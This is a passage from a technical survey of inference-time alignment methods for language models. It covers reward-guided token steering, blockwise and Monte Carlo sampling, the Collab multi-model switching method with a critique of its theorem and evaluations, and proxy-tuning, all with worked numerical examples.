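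Their replacement, FaRMA, scores each prefix by the best answer that can follow it. Training alternates between two losses. One is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers. The other is

½ (V(s) − max V(s + z))²

where the maximum runs over all next tokens z. If the loss were zero everywhere, the reward of the best possible ending would pass back to every earlier prefix. FaRMA outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary at once, which makes the maximum cheap to compute and reduces steering to one reward-model call per token.

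FaRMA's target is the optimal Q-function from the previous section, so it too ignores how unlikely the best ending is. Learning it is also error-prone, because a maximum over tens of thousands of estimates tends to pick one that is too high by accident. FaRMA applies the second loss only to prefixes of preferred answers, so many of the tokens in that maximum lead to text unlike anything in its training data.

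The 2025 comparison covered 100 Reddit summaries, and the standard errors of the rewards were between 0.14 and 0.19. CARDS, which appears in the table, samples whole segments of text and uses a reward threshold to decide which ones to keep.

| Method | Average reward | Total generation time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | 0.98 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 |
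| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |

FaRMA's speed advantage is the firmest result because it follows from the design. In this test, FaRMA made one scoring call per token, while ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding each made ten. The ranking by reward is less certain because the sample is small, the summariser has only a billion parameters, and the FaRMA paper used its own setups of the rival methods. On 50 dialogue prompts, FaRMA scored 1.80 and CARDS 1.92, a difference well within the margin of error.

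GenARM, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, reaches one call per token by another route. *PARM* (2025) explains that its reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and that the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that π_r gives to its tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Training uses ordinary preference pairs, and each token has its own share of the reward from the start. During decoding, the probability of token z is proportional to π₀(z | s) × π_r(z | s)^λ. For several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM trains a separate reward model for each and adds their outputs using weights the user chooses. *PARM* and *UniARM* (2026) train a single model for all the objectives.

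GenARM's token scores don't exactly reproduce the sequence-level optimum, because π_r doesn't depend on how likely the frozen model is to write each ending. In the earlier example, prefix a leads to a reward of 1, and prefix b leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose a has one possible ending and b has two. A perfectly fitted π_r gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), so b gets (1 + 7.39)/(2.72 + 1 + 7.39), or 0.76. If the frozen model gives a and b equal probability, the steered probability of b is also 0.76, which is higher than the sequence-level optimum of 0.61 because b has more endings.

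### Tokens, blocks and whole answers

All of these scores can guide the choice of each token, but a system can also choose between longer pieces of text. Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise selection samples N continuations from the frozen model, each M tokens long. The prefix scorer rates each one, and the system adds the best to the prefix and repeats the process until it accepts a block that ends the answer. With M = 1 the system chooses between single tokens, and with M as long as the answer it performs best-of-N sampling.

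Blockwise selection can show the user the first M tokens as soon as it has chosen them, while best-of-N has to wait for complete answers. It also needs fewer scoring calls than ARGS. For a 128-token answer with N = 4 and M = 32, the scorer rates 16 blocks, while ARGS with ten candidates per token would need 1,280 scores.

Repeated selection moves the output further from the reference model than a single selection with the same N. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence for an answer of L tokens by

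⌈L/M⌉ × (log N − (N − 1)/N)

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. In the example there are four blocks, and each contributes at most log 4 − 3/4 = 0.64, so the bound is 2.5. Best-of-N reaches the same bound at about N = 34. It would have to write 34 × 128 = 4,352 tokens, while blockwise selection writes 512. This is consistent with Mudgal and colleagues' finding that blockwise selection matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples.

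The bound on divergence rises quickly as blocks get shorter. With N = 4, it is 5.1 for blocks of 16 tokens and 81 for single tokens (M = 1), which is far above the limit of 10 that Mudgal and colleagues use for comparisons. The actual divergence at M = 1 is usually much lower than the bound, because the four sampled tokens are often the same.

Blockwise selection can choose only among continuations that the frozen model writes. If a good next token has a probability of 0.01, four samples will include it about 4% of the time, while the tokenwise rule can raise its probability directly. Strict selection can also make answers to the same prompt more alike. In the 2025 comparison, Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each dialogue prompt and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.86 for CARDS, 0.29 for unsteered sampling and 0.24 for FaRMA.

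### Sampling from the tilted distribution

Best-of-N and blockwise selection always keep the top-scoring candidate. A larger N therefore pushes the output further towards text that the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. Some recent methods instead approximate the sequence-level optimum, also called the tilted distribution. The steering strength fixes this distribution in advance, and extra computation only brings the output closer to it.

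*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical technique, to maintain a set of partial answers called particles. The frozen model extends every particle by a block of tokens, and a reward for the new prefix multiplies the particle's weight. When the weights become too uneven, the algorithm draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, which copies the promising ones and drops most of the rest. The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size, 1 / Σw², where the weights w sum to one. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, so they carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

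Weights based only on the text so far can eliminate a particle that was about to improve. An exact weight would include a lookahead term, which averages the future reward factors over all possible continuations. If the only reward comes at the end, with a factor of exp(λr), the lookahead term is exp(λV_soft), so this method also needs the soft value. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to estimate it, while Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate it by sampling continuations. To save computation, they use weights based only on the text so far during ordinary generation, and sample continuations only when resampling produces duplicates of a low-reward particle. The algorithm then rewrites the last blocks of a duplicate, estimates the lookahead term for the old and new versions, and uses the ratio to decide whether to accept the change.

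With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500. It outperformed both best-of-N and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. The reward may not account for all of the improvement, because the target distribution can also raise the frozen model's own probabilities to a power above one. This favours answers that were already likely under the model. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues cite earlier work in which this sharpening alone performed about as well as reinforcement learning.

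Energy-based decoding, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, never scores an unfinished answer. The frozen model first writes four complete answers, and the best of them becomes the current answer. The algorithm then divides it into blocks, picks a boundary at random, keeps everything before the boundary and lets the frozen model rewrite the rest. The reward model scores the new answer, and the algorithm accepts it with probability

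min(1, exp(λ(A_new − A_current)))

where A is the reward minus the average of the first four rewards, divided by their standard deviation. It always accepts a better answer and sometimes a worse one. With λ = 1, an answer that is 0.7 standard deviations worse has a 50% chance. The procedure is a form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution without computing its normalising constant. The acceptance rule usually contains the probabilities of both answers as well, but these cancel because the frozen model writes every proposal.

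Two details make the sampling less exact than the theory. First, the cancellation requires the choice of boundary to be independent of the current answer, but the algorithm divides each answer into the same number of blocks, so the possible boundaries move whenever the length changes. Second, dividing by the standard deviation changes the steering strength from prompt to prompt. If the first four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, differences in raw reward are multiplied by ten.

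Wang and colleagues developed the method for pre-trained models without instruction tuning, which often continue a question instead of answering it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 8.8 to 44.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on tasks with objective answers rose from 0.398 to 0.557. A model that often fails to answer at all has a lot of room for improvement, so gains this large are unlikely in a model that already follows instructions.

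*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) also scores only complete answers, but its method, AISP, steers the model by adding random noise to the vector from which it computes its logits, at every position in the answer. AISP generates a batch of answers, gives more weight to the noise that produced high rewards, and centres the next batch's noise on the weighted average. It reached higher rewards than best-of-N for the same number of samples. It needs access to the model's internal activations, which an interface that returns only text or logits does not provide.

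### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Many tokens leave little to decide. After "The capital of France is", the frozen model is almost certain of the next word, and scoring ten alternatives wastes computation. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ π₀(z | s) log π₀(z | s)

The three-way choice in the drug example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, and steering must add 4.6 to the unlikely token's logit just to make the two equally likely.

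*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* intervenes only at tokens where the frozen model is uncertain and lets that model generate the rest. If it steers a fifth of the tokens in a 100-token answer, a method that scores ten candidates per token needs 200 reward calls instead of 1,000. The output also stays closer to the reference model, because the unsteered tokens add nothing to the KL divergence.

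*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses entropy to trigger a different kind of intervention. When uncertainty is high, the method inserts a few "nudging tokens" that redirect the text after them. It constructs these tokens from the gradient of an off-the-shelf reward model, which indicates how changing the input would change the score. The method can therefore reach continuations that the frozen model would rarely propose, which best-of-N cannot do. Lin and Zhang report consistent improvements on safety, helpfulness and reasoning tests, with little extra computation. The method requires the reward model's weights, since a score alone provides no gradient.

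Entropy is an imperfect guide to where steering matters, because a model can be confident and wrong. If the frozen model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99 at the start of its answer to a dangerous request, the entropy is 0.06, so the system doesn't intervene. To change such confident responses, a developer has to steer at low-entropy tokens too, or use a trigger that depends on the reward.

### Costs and failures of each design

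For the table, we assume that a reward model for finished answers already exists. As before, k is the number of candidate tokens, N the number of parallel continuations or particles, and M the block length.

| Method | What must be trained | Calls per token, beyond ordinary decoding | Delay before first output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Nothing | k reward-model calls | One token | Scores a prefix as if the answer ended there |
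| CD-FUDGE, CD-Q | Prefix scorer | 1 scorer call, or k if the scorer has a single output | One token | Predicts the reward without further steering |
| Transfer Q* | Nothing, if a suitable tuned model exists | k completions of the answer, each with a reward-model call | One token, after k completions | Noisy estimates at very high cost |
| PARGS | Reward model for prefixes | k reward-model calls | One token | Underrates a good prefix that often leads to poor answers in the data |
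| GenARM | Reward model that is itself a language model | 1 reward-model call | One token | Ignores how likely the frozen model is to write each ending |
| FaRMA | Reward model with one output per vocabulary token | 1 reward-model call | One token | Overrates prefixes whose best ending is very unlikely |
| Blockwise selection | Prefix scorer | N − 1 extra model calls and N/M scorer calls | M tokens | Misses continuations that the frozen model rarely writes |
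| Sequential Monte Carlo | Nothing, if a reward for prefixes exists | N − 1 extra model calls and N/M reward calls, plus some lookahead | Whole answer | Drops slow starters and fills up with copies |
| Energy-based decoding | Nothing | Four full answers, then one partial rewrite and one reward call per step | Whole answer, after all rewrites | Stops before it has moved far from its first answer |
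| Gradient-guided reward optimisation | Nothing | None at confident tokens, reward-model gradients at uncertain ones | One token | Leaves confident mistakes alone |

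## Switching between several models at each token

The methods described so far take every token of an answer from one frozen model, even when another model helps score it. Collab lets several models supply the tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the user doesn't know the rewards used to train these models, so the system has to determine at each token which model best serves the target reward.

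### The selection rule

At each step, every model in the pool reads the same prefix and proposes a number of candidate tokens, ten in the experiments. Collab scores each candidate, appends the best one to the prefix, and gives the longer prefix to all the models. The score of token z from model j is

J_j(s, z) = Q_j(s, z) − α × KL(π_j(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

Q_j is the average target reward when model j writes the rest of the answer after z. The KL divergence measures how much model j's probabilities for the whole vocabulary differ from those of the reference model, and α, which equals 1/λ, sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

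Suppose model 1 offers two tokens and model 2 offers one:

| Candidate | Q | KL of the model | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, first token | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Model 1, second token | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Collab appends model 1's second token at α = 1 and model 2's token at α = 0.2. The two tokens have equal scores at α = 0.75. The penalty is the same for both of model 1's tokens, so it can change which model Collab selects but never the ranking of tokens from the same model.

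This differs from the steering rule in the earlier sections, which starts from the reference model's probability for each token, so an improbable token needs a higher value to be chosen. Collab has no term for this probability. If a model stays close to the reference model on average but proposes one very odd token, that token receives no extra penalty.

Collab's output also diverges more from the reference model than the penalty suggests. The system always picks the top-scoring candidate, so it effectively gives that token a probability of 1. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.2, the divergence is log 5, or 1.61, but the penalty in model 1's score in the example was only 0.10. A user who needs to limit divergence would have to measure it separately.

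The right α, like the right λ, depends on the scale of the reward, but Chakraborty and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. They describe the reference model as a supervised fine-tuned model but don't name one in their list of experimental set-ups.

The rule also requires all the models to use the same tokenizer. Otherwise model 2 can't directly continue from model 1's token, and the KL divergence has no common vocabulary to sum over. The experiments avoid this problem because each pair of models comes from the same base family, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2 7B.

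### What one answer costs

Chakraborty and colleagues don't say how many rollouts they used for each estimate of Q or how long these were, so the following count is only an illustration. With two models, ten candidates from each at each step, one rollout per candidate, and an answer of 128 tokens, decoding requires 2 × 10 × 128 = 2,560 rollouts, each with a reward-model call. Rollouts get shorter as the answer grows, but they still total about 163,000 generated tokens. Best-of-N could choose among about 1,270 complete answers generated from the same number of tokens.

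The paper reports the hardware, two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards, but not the run time. It gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for the generated text. An answer of that length would need about 42 million tokens of full rollouts, so the experiments must have used much shorter answers, much shorter rollouts, or both.

*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Collab as generating "a few more tokens" after each candidate to estimate Q. Short rollouts would save most of the computation, but the reward model would score unfinished text, which complete rollouts are meant to avoid.

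A single rollout also gives a poor estimate of the average reward. In the earlier drug example, "safe" earned a reward of −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, which averages 0. Suppose "untested" always earns 2. With one rollout each, "safe" looks better 25% of the time. With four each, it looks better only 0.4% of the time and ties in about 5% of cases, but this raises the number of rollouts from 2,560 to 10,240.

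### The greedy shortcut

Even exact values of Q_j would not make Collab choose the best sequence of models. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the optimal choice in an appendix. At the last token, the system only has to pick the model with the highest expected reward. At the second-to-last token, it must also account for which model it will pick next, and so on back to the start of the answer. This dynamic programming is infeasible for text because two models can divide up 128 tokens in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways, and each division may produce a different answer.

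Collab therefore scores a candidate as if the model that proposed it will write everything that follows, even though it compares the models again at the next token and may switch. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a "crude proxy" for the optimal rule.

Xiong and colleagues give an example in which the proxy fails. Two models never agree on the next token. The reward gives a point for each token that matches model 1's choice in the first third of the answer, and for each token that matches model 2's choice after that. In a 90-token answer, model 1 alone earns 30 points and model 2 alone earns 60, while switching from model 1 to model 2 after 30 tokens would earn all 90. At the first token, Collab compares 30 with 60 and picks model 2. The points model 1 could still earn only decrease from there, so Collab stays with model 2 and earns 60 points, the same as model 2 alone.

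The example assumes that each model proposes a single token. If model 2 proposed ten candidates and model 1's choice was among them, Collab would score that token at 61 (one point now and 60 later) and choose it. A longer list of candidates can therefore partly make up for the shortcut. But a chat model is unlikely to list the technical term that a chemistry model would start with, and a pool of models should help most in such cases.

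### The theorem on Collab's shortfall

Chakraborty and colleagues support the method with a bound on Δ, the gap in expected target reward between the optimal policy for the target and Collab:

Δ ≤ min over j of [δ_j + α KL(π_j ‖ π₀)] + β KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀)

The first term, δ_j, is the largest difference between the target reward and model j's hidden reward on any possible continuation. The second is the penalty from the selection rule at the current token. The bound uses the model with the smallest sum of these two terms. The last term, which is the same for every model, is the penalty β from fine-tuning times the divergence of the optimal policy's distribution over whole continuations, ρ*, from the reference model's, ρ₀.

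For example, suppose the target reward ranges from 0 to 1, δ is 0.30 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2, α = 1, and the divergences are those from the worked step. The sums are then 0.40 for model 1 and 0.55 for model 2, and the bound uses the smaller one. If β is 0.05 and the optimal policy's divergence is 8, the last term adds 0.40, so the shortfall is at most 0.80.

That is already weak for a reward between 0 and 1, and the proof supports only a weaker bound. It splits Δ into two parts and bounds each by an expression that contains δ_j, so the sum should contain 2δ_j, but the theorem has δ_j only once. With the correction, the bound in the example is 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10, which excludes no possible value of Δ.

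The proof has a more serious gap. Chakraborty and colleagues say it follows from the definition of the algorithm that Collab's score J is at least as high as that of every model in the pool. But suppose the pool contains only the reference model, which gives four tokens equal probability, and all four lead to the same reward Q. The model's divergence from itself is zero, so it scores Q. Collab puts all its probability on one of the four tokens, which gives a divergence of log 4, so it scores Q − 1.39α. The theorem may still be true in some form, but this proof doesn't establish it. The proof also assumes that every model is the exact optimum for its hidden reward, with the same β and the same reference model, which is unlikely for models that different teams tuned by different methods.

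A user also could not calculate the bound, because the method assumes that the rewards behind the models are hidden, which leaves δ_j unknown. δ_j is a maximum over all continuations, so one bizarre text on which the two rewards differ can set its value, even if no model would ever write that text.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from the theorem that Collab will improve on the best model in the pool, but a bound on the distance from the optimum can't show this. If the optimum earns 1.0 and the best single model 0.8, a bound of 0.5 means Collab could earn as little as 0.5. The same steps of the proof give a tighter bound for a single model, 2δ_j + β KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀), because the α term drops out. In the example, the bound is 0.90 for model 2 and 1.10 for Collab. At best, the theorem means that a user who doesn't know which model suits the target might lose little by letting Collab choose,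 and even that depends on repairing the proof.

### Generalised policy improvement

An older reinforcement learning paper, *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), does prove that switching between policies is at least as good as following the best single one. Its rule, generalised policy improvement, applies to a set of policies whose Q-functions are known for a new task. At each state, the rule compares the Q-values of every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest. If the Q-functions are exact, the resulting policy's expected return from every state is at least as high as that of any policy in the set.

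In text generation, the best score never falls from one token to the next. Suppose the best score at some token is 0.70, from model 2. This means model 2 would earn an average reward of 0.70 if it finished the answer alone from there. At the next token, model 2 is still in the pool, and at least one of its possible tokens must score 0.70 or more, because an average can't exceed its highest component. At the first token, the best score is at least as high as each model's own expected reward, and at the final token it equals the reward of the finished answer.

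Collab without the KL term satisfies this argument if its values are exact and each candidate list contains at least one token whose value is at least the model's own average. Ten tokens will usually be enough, but a list can miss this threshold if most of the value lies in rare tokens that aren't on it.

The guarantee no longer holds when the KL term is included. Suppose continuing with model 1 would give a reward of 0.9 and its divergence at the current token is 0.60, while continuing with model 2 would give 0.5 and its divergence is 0.10. At α = 1 the scores are 0.30 and 0.40, so Collab takes model 2's token. If continuing with either model after that token gives 0.5, the answer's reward is 0.5 instead of the 0.9 that model 1 would have reached alone. Some users would accept a lower reward to stay close to the reference model, but the penalty covers only the current token, and model 2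 may drift much further than model 1 in the rest of the answer.

A later theorem shows how to include such a cost properly. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) extends generalised policy improvement to an objective that adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness, at every step. Each Q-function includes the bonuses that its policy will collect later, and the new policy samples actions with probability proportional to exp(max Q_i(s, z)/α) instead of always taking the best one. A KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus plus a reward of α log π₀(z | s) for each token, so the result carries over to

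π(z | s) ∝ π₀(z | s) × exp(max Q_i(s, z)/α)

where Q_i is now model i's expected reward minus α times its later drift. This is the steering rule from the earlier sections, with the most favourable model supplying the value of each token. It does at least as well as every model in the pool on reward minus total drift, provided that the Q-functions are exact.

Barreto and colleagues' rule also scores every action under every policy, whereas Collab scores a model's candidates only by that model's own completions. In the 90-token example, their rule would also score model 1's first token with model 2 writing the rest, which is worth 61 points against 60 for model 2's own token. It would choose model 1's token, repeat that choice 29 times, and end with all 90 points. Collab could do the same if each model also completed the other's candidates. With two models, that would double the illustrative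 count to 5,120 rollouts.

Errors in the values weaken all of these guarantees. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, a single choice can lose up to 2ε, because the estimate may be ε too high for the chosen token and ε too low for a better one. Over 128 tokens with ε = 0.01, the bound on the total loss is 2.56, which is more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. In Barreto and colleagues' guarantee, the error term is 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, so it equals 200ε when γ = 0.99.

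In *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) study a closely related rule, which at each step follows the policy with the highest estimated value. They prove that it performs nearly as well as the best single policy if the estimates are accurate enough, but the squared error their proof allows shrinks with the fourth power of the task's length. They also give an example in which a tiny error reverses the first choice, so that the rule earns nothing instead of almost one point per step.

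In tests with a simulated robot arm, Hussing and colleagues' method always matched or beat the better of two policies, and it completed some tasks that neither could complete alone. Switching can therefore do things that no member of the pool can. But the method learned its value estimates from many practice runs on each task, while Collab must estimate them from scratch for every prefix.

### The seven evaluations

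Chakraborty and colleagues tested Collab on pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters each. Four evaluations used Berkeley Nectar, a dataset of questions and multi-turn conversations, and three used HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Two of the three baselines were the individual models, each steered towards the target reward with *Transfer Q*, the single-model rollout method described in the previous section. The third was best-of-N, which used the target reward to choose among ordinary samples from the individual models.

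GPT-4 rated the answers to 300 random prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and insight. The table gives the win-tie rate, the percentage of comparisons in which Collab's answer scored at least as high as the baseline's.

| Data | Model 1 | Model 2 | Against model 1 | Against model 2 | Against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | Zephyr-7B-α | Starling-7B-α | 70.78 | 67.41 | 68.54 |
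| Nectar | Zephyr-7B-α | Zephyr-7B-β | 71.89 | 63.56 | 69.24 |
| Nectar | Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B-DPO | Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B | 69.38 | 55.10 | 61.22 |
| Nectar | Dolphin-2.6-Mistral-7B-DPO | Starling-7B-α | 60.00 | 65.00 | 66.32 |
| HH-RLHF | Zephyr-7B-α | Starling-7B-α | 57.14 | 58.69 | 50.00 |
| HH-RLHF | Dolphin-2.6-Mistral-7B-DPO | Starling-7B-α | 64.28 | 61.05 | 73.75 |
| HH-RLHF | Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B-DPO | Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B | 59.42 | 71.92 | 65.00 |

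The rates range from 50.00% to 73.75%, with an average of 64.3%. Ties count as successes here too, and Chakraborty and colleagues don't report them separately. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, two equal systems each get a win-tie rate of 60%, and six of the 21 rates are no higher than that. The average of 64.3% would mean equality if 29% of comparisons were ties, which is possible on a ten-point scale. In the evaluation with a rate of 50.00%, Collab lost half of its comparisons with best-of-N and won at most half.

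The number of comparisons is also unclear. Seventeen of the 21 percentages don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 300 (70.78%, for example, would be 212.3), so GPT-4's ratings may be missing for some prompts, or the figures may be averages over several runs. With 300 comparisons, the standard error of each rate would be almost 3 percentage points, and larger with fewer comparisons. The seven evaluations use only four different pairs of models, so they are not fully independent.

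Chakraborty and colleagues report that Collab achieved up to 1.56 times the average target reward of the best earlier decoding method. Their charts cover six of the seven evaluations and show Collab ahead in all six. This lead is expected, because Collab chose every token using the same reward model that scored the results. The baselines also used the target reward, but Collab could choose from two models' candidates at each step.

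The size of the lead means little. The charts show normalised rewards:

(baseline's average − minimum) / (Collab's average − minimum)

where the minimum is the lowest reward obtained on the dataset. Collab therefore always scores exactly 1. Suppose Collab averages 2.0 and a baseline 1.5. If the minimum is 0.6, the baseline's normalised score is 0.64 and Collab appears 1.56 times as good. If one terrible answer lowers the minimum to −3, the baseline gets 0.90 and the ratio falls to 1.11. The raw ratio would be no better, since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A difference in raw reward with its standard error would have been more informative.

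Collab also scored highest on diversity and coherence in the three evaluations for which the paper reports them. Diversity here means few repeated phrases. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer, so restating the question can raise the score.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't state N for best-of-N, so it isn't clear whether that baseline used about as much compute as Collab. They also don't include a model fine-tuned on the target reward, so their experiments can't show how much of the benefit of fine-tuning Collab recovers, even though the reason for using Collab is to avoid fine-tuning. In a later test, described in the next section, Xiong and colleagues found that Collab's average accuracy was below that of the best single model.

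Two further experiments examined the make-up of the pool. In the first, switching between two different models raised the average reward above that of either model alone, while switching between two similar models gave poor results. This makes sense because similar models propose mostly the same tokens, which leaves little to choose from. The second row of the table fits this result less well, since Zephyr-7B-α and Zephyr-7B-β are versions of the same chat model, yet their win-tie rates are among the highest.

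In the other experiment, the average reward rose as Chakraborty and colleagues added more models. But each new model also adds ten candidates per token, and picking the best of 40 candidates would give a higher score than picking the best of 20 even if they all came from one model. Separating the effect of more models from the effect of more candidates would require keeping the total number of candidates fixed as models are added.

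### Two printed answers

Chakraborty and colleagues print several of Collab's answers, including one to an old puzzle: if one and a half chickens lay one and a half eggs in one and a half days, how many eggs will nine chickens lay in nine days? The first model alone used a rate of 1.5 eggs per chicken per day and answered 135, which is wrong even at that rate. The second model alone used a rate of one egg per chicken per day and answered 81. Collab calculated that one chicken lays an egg every 1.5 days, or two-thirds of an egg per day, and correctly answered 54. The rest of the solution is routine multiplication, so a better choice at the few tokens that set the daily rate was enough to correct the answer.

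Another prompt is a question about what 2 looks like, given that 0 looks like O and 1 looks like I. A natural answer is Z. Collab's response described the numeral as "a horizontal line with two vertical strokes", which is false, and went on to Egyptian hieroglyphs. The selection rule has no separate check for truth, so a false description is chosen if the reward model predicts that it will lead to a high score.

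## Blending predictions, training a router and merging whole answers

Collab scores each candidate token by the reward it would eventually lead to, and most of its compute goes to the trial completions used to estimate that reward. A system can combine frozen models with less compute by adding their logits, training a network to choose among them, or having each model write a whole answer and another model merge the answers.

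### Borrowing the effect of tuning from a small model

Fine-tuning a small model costs much less than fine-tuning a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, transfer the effect from one to the other during decoding. Their method, proxy-tuning, runs three models on the same prefix: a large untuned model, a small tuned model, and the small model as it was before tuning. The score of each token is

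logit(z) = large(z) + small tuned(z) − small untuned(z)

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities. The rule therefore multiplies each token's probability under the large model by the ratio of its probabilities under the two small ones, then rescales the results to sum to one. For the prefix "The drug is", this could give:

| | "safe" | "probably" | "untested" |
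|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of tuned to untuned | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Large model, proxy-tuned | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Proxy-tuning is closely related to the steering rule from the earlier sections. The log-ratio between an ideally tuned model and its untuned version reflects soft values, so the small pair supplies the value of each token and the system needs no reward model. But this value assumes that the small model will write the rest of the answer. The first step of a difficult proof may be a bad choice for a small model that would fail to complete the proof, but a good choice for a large model that could complete it.

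The results are consistent with this weakness. Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its Chat version to steer the untuned Llama 2 70B, and compared the result with the 70B Chat model, which Meta had tuned directly.

| Test | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B Chat | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy on word problems | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
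| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap on average. That average includes a test on which the proxy-tuned model beat the Chat model, and capping this test at 100% lowers the average to about 83%. Much of the improvement also comes from the small model. The 7B Chat model alone scores 82.5 on AlpacaFarm and 23.0 on GSM8K, so the 70B model adds 5.5 and 9 points respectively.

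On programming, the combination did worse than its small tuned model, a 7B Python specialist, in three of four comparisons. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the 70B combination solved 50.6%, the specialist alone 53.6%, and a directly tuned 70B model 67.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pre-training doesn't help once a model has specialised in a domain.

A multiplier on the difference between the small models acts as the steering strength. In the three-token example, a multiplier of 2 raises the probability of "untested" from 0.32 to 0.61. When Liu and colleagues raised the multiplier from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful. They were most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

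If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the two 7B models add 20% to the computation needed to run a 70B model, but they more than double the computation needed to run a 13B model. Like Collab, proxy-tuning requires its models to share a vocabulary, because otherwise the small models may have no matching logit to add. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by having the models predict the next byte instead of the next token. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B steered by a pair of OLMo 2 1B models consistently outperformed both the untuned 8B model and the tuned 1B model.

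Limited access to logits is another obstacle with commercial models. The interface to GPT-3.5 returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partial answer. Liu and colleagues therefore tested proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 only with multiple-choice questions about recent news, where it raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Even this small gain is an optimistic estimate, because they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those same questions.

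A small tuned model can also help by writing the beginning of the answer. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a large untuned model checks a 3B model's draft and takes over once the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to six consecutive draft tokens is at least 0.8. With Llama 3 70B as the large model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 2.5% to 20.1%, compared with 3.0% for best-of-N, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 82.2%. On several other tests, the draft and the whole answer had the same 512-token limit, so the small model may have written some of those answers alone.

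### Blending models tuned for different goals

Proxy-tuning adds the effect of one round of tuning. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, blend several models, each tuned for a different reward, in proportions that the user chooses. Their multi-objective decoding gives model i a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted logits:

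logit(z) = w₁ × logit₁(z) + w₂ × logit₂(z) + …

The justification comes from the sequence-level optimum. If each model is optimal for its own reward rᵢ, with the same reference model and the same penalty β, it gives an answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β). Raising each of these probabilities to the power wᵢ and multiplying them gives π₀(y | x) × exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/β), up to a constant, which is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. The user doesn't need to know the rewards, because the tuned models already contain them. However, the target has to be a weighted sum of rewards for which tuned models already exist, whereas Collab accepts any reward model as its target.

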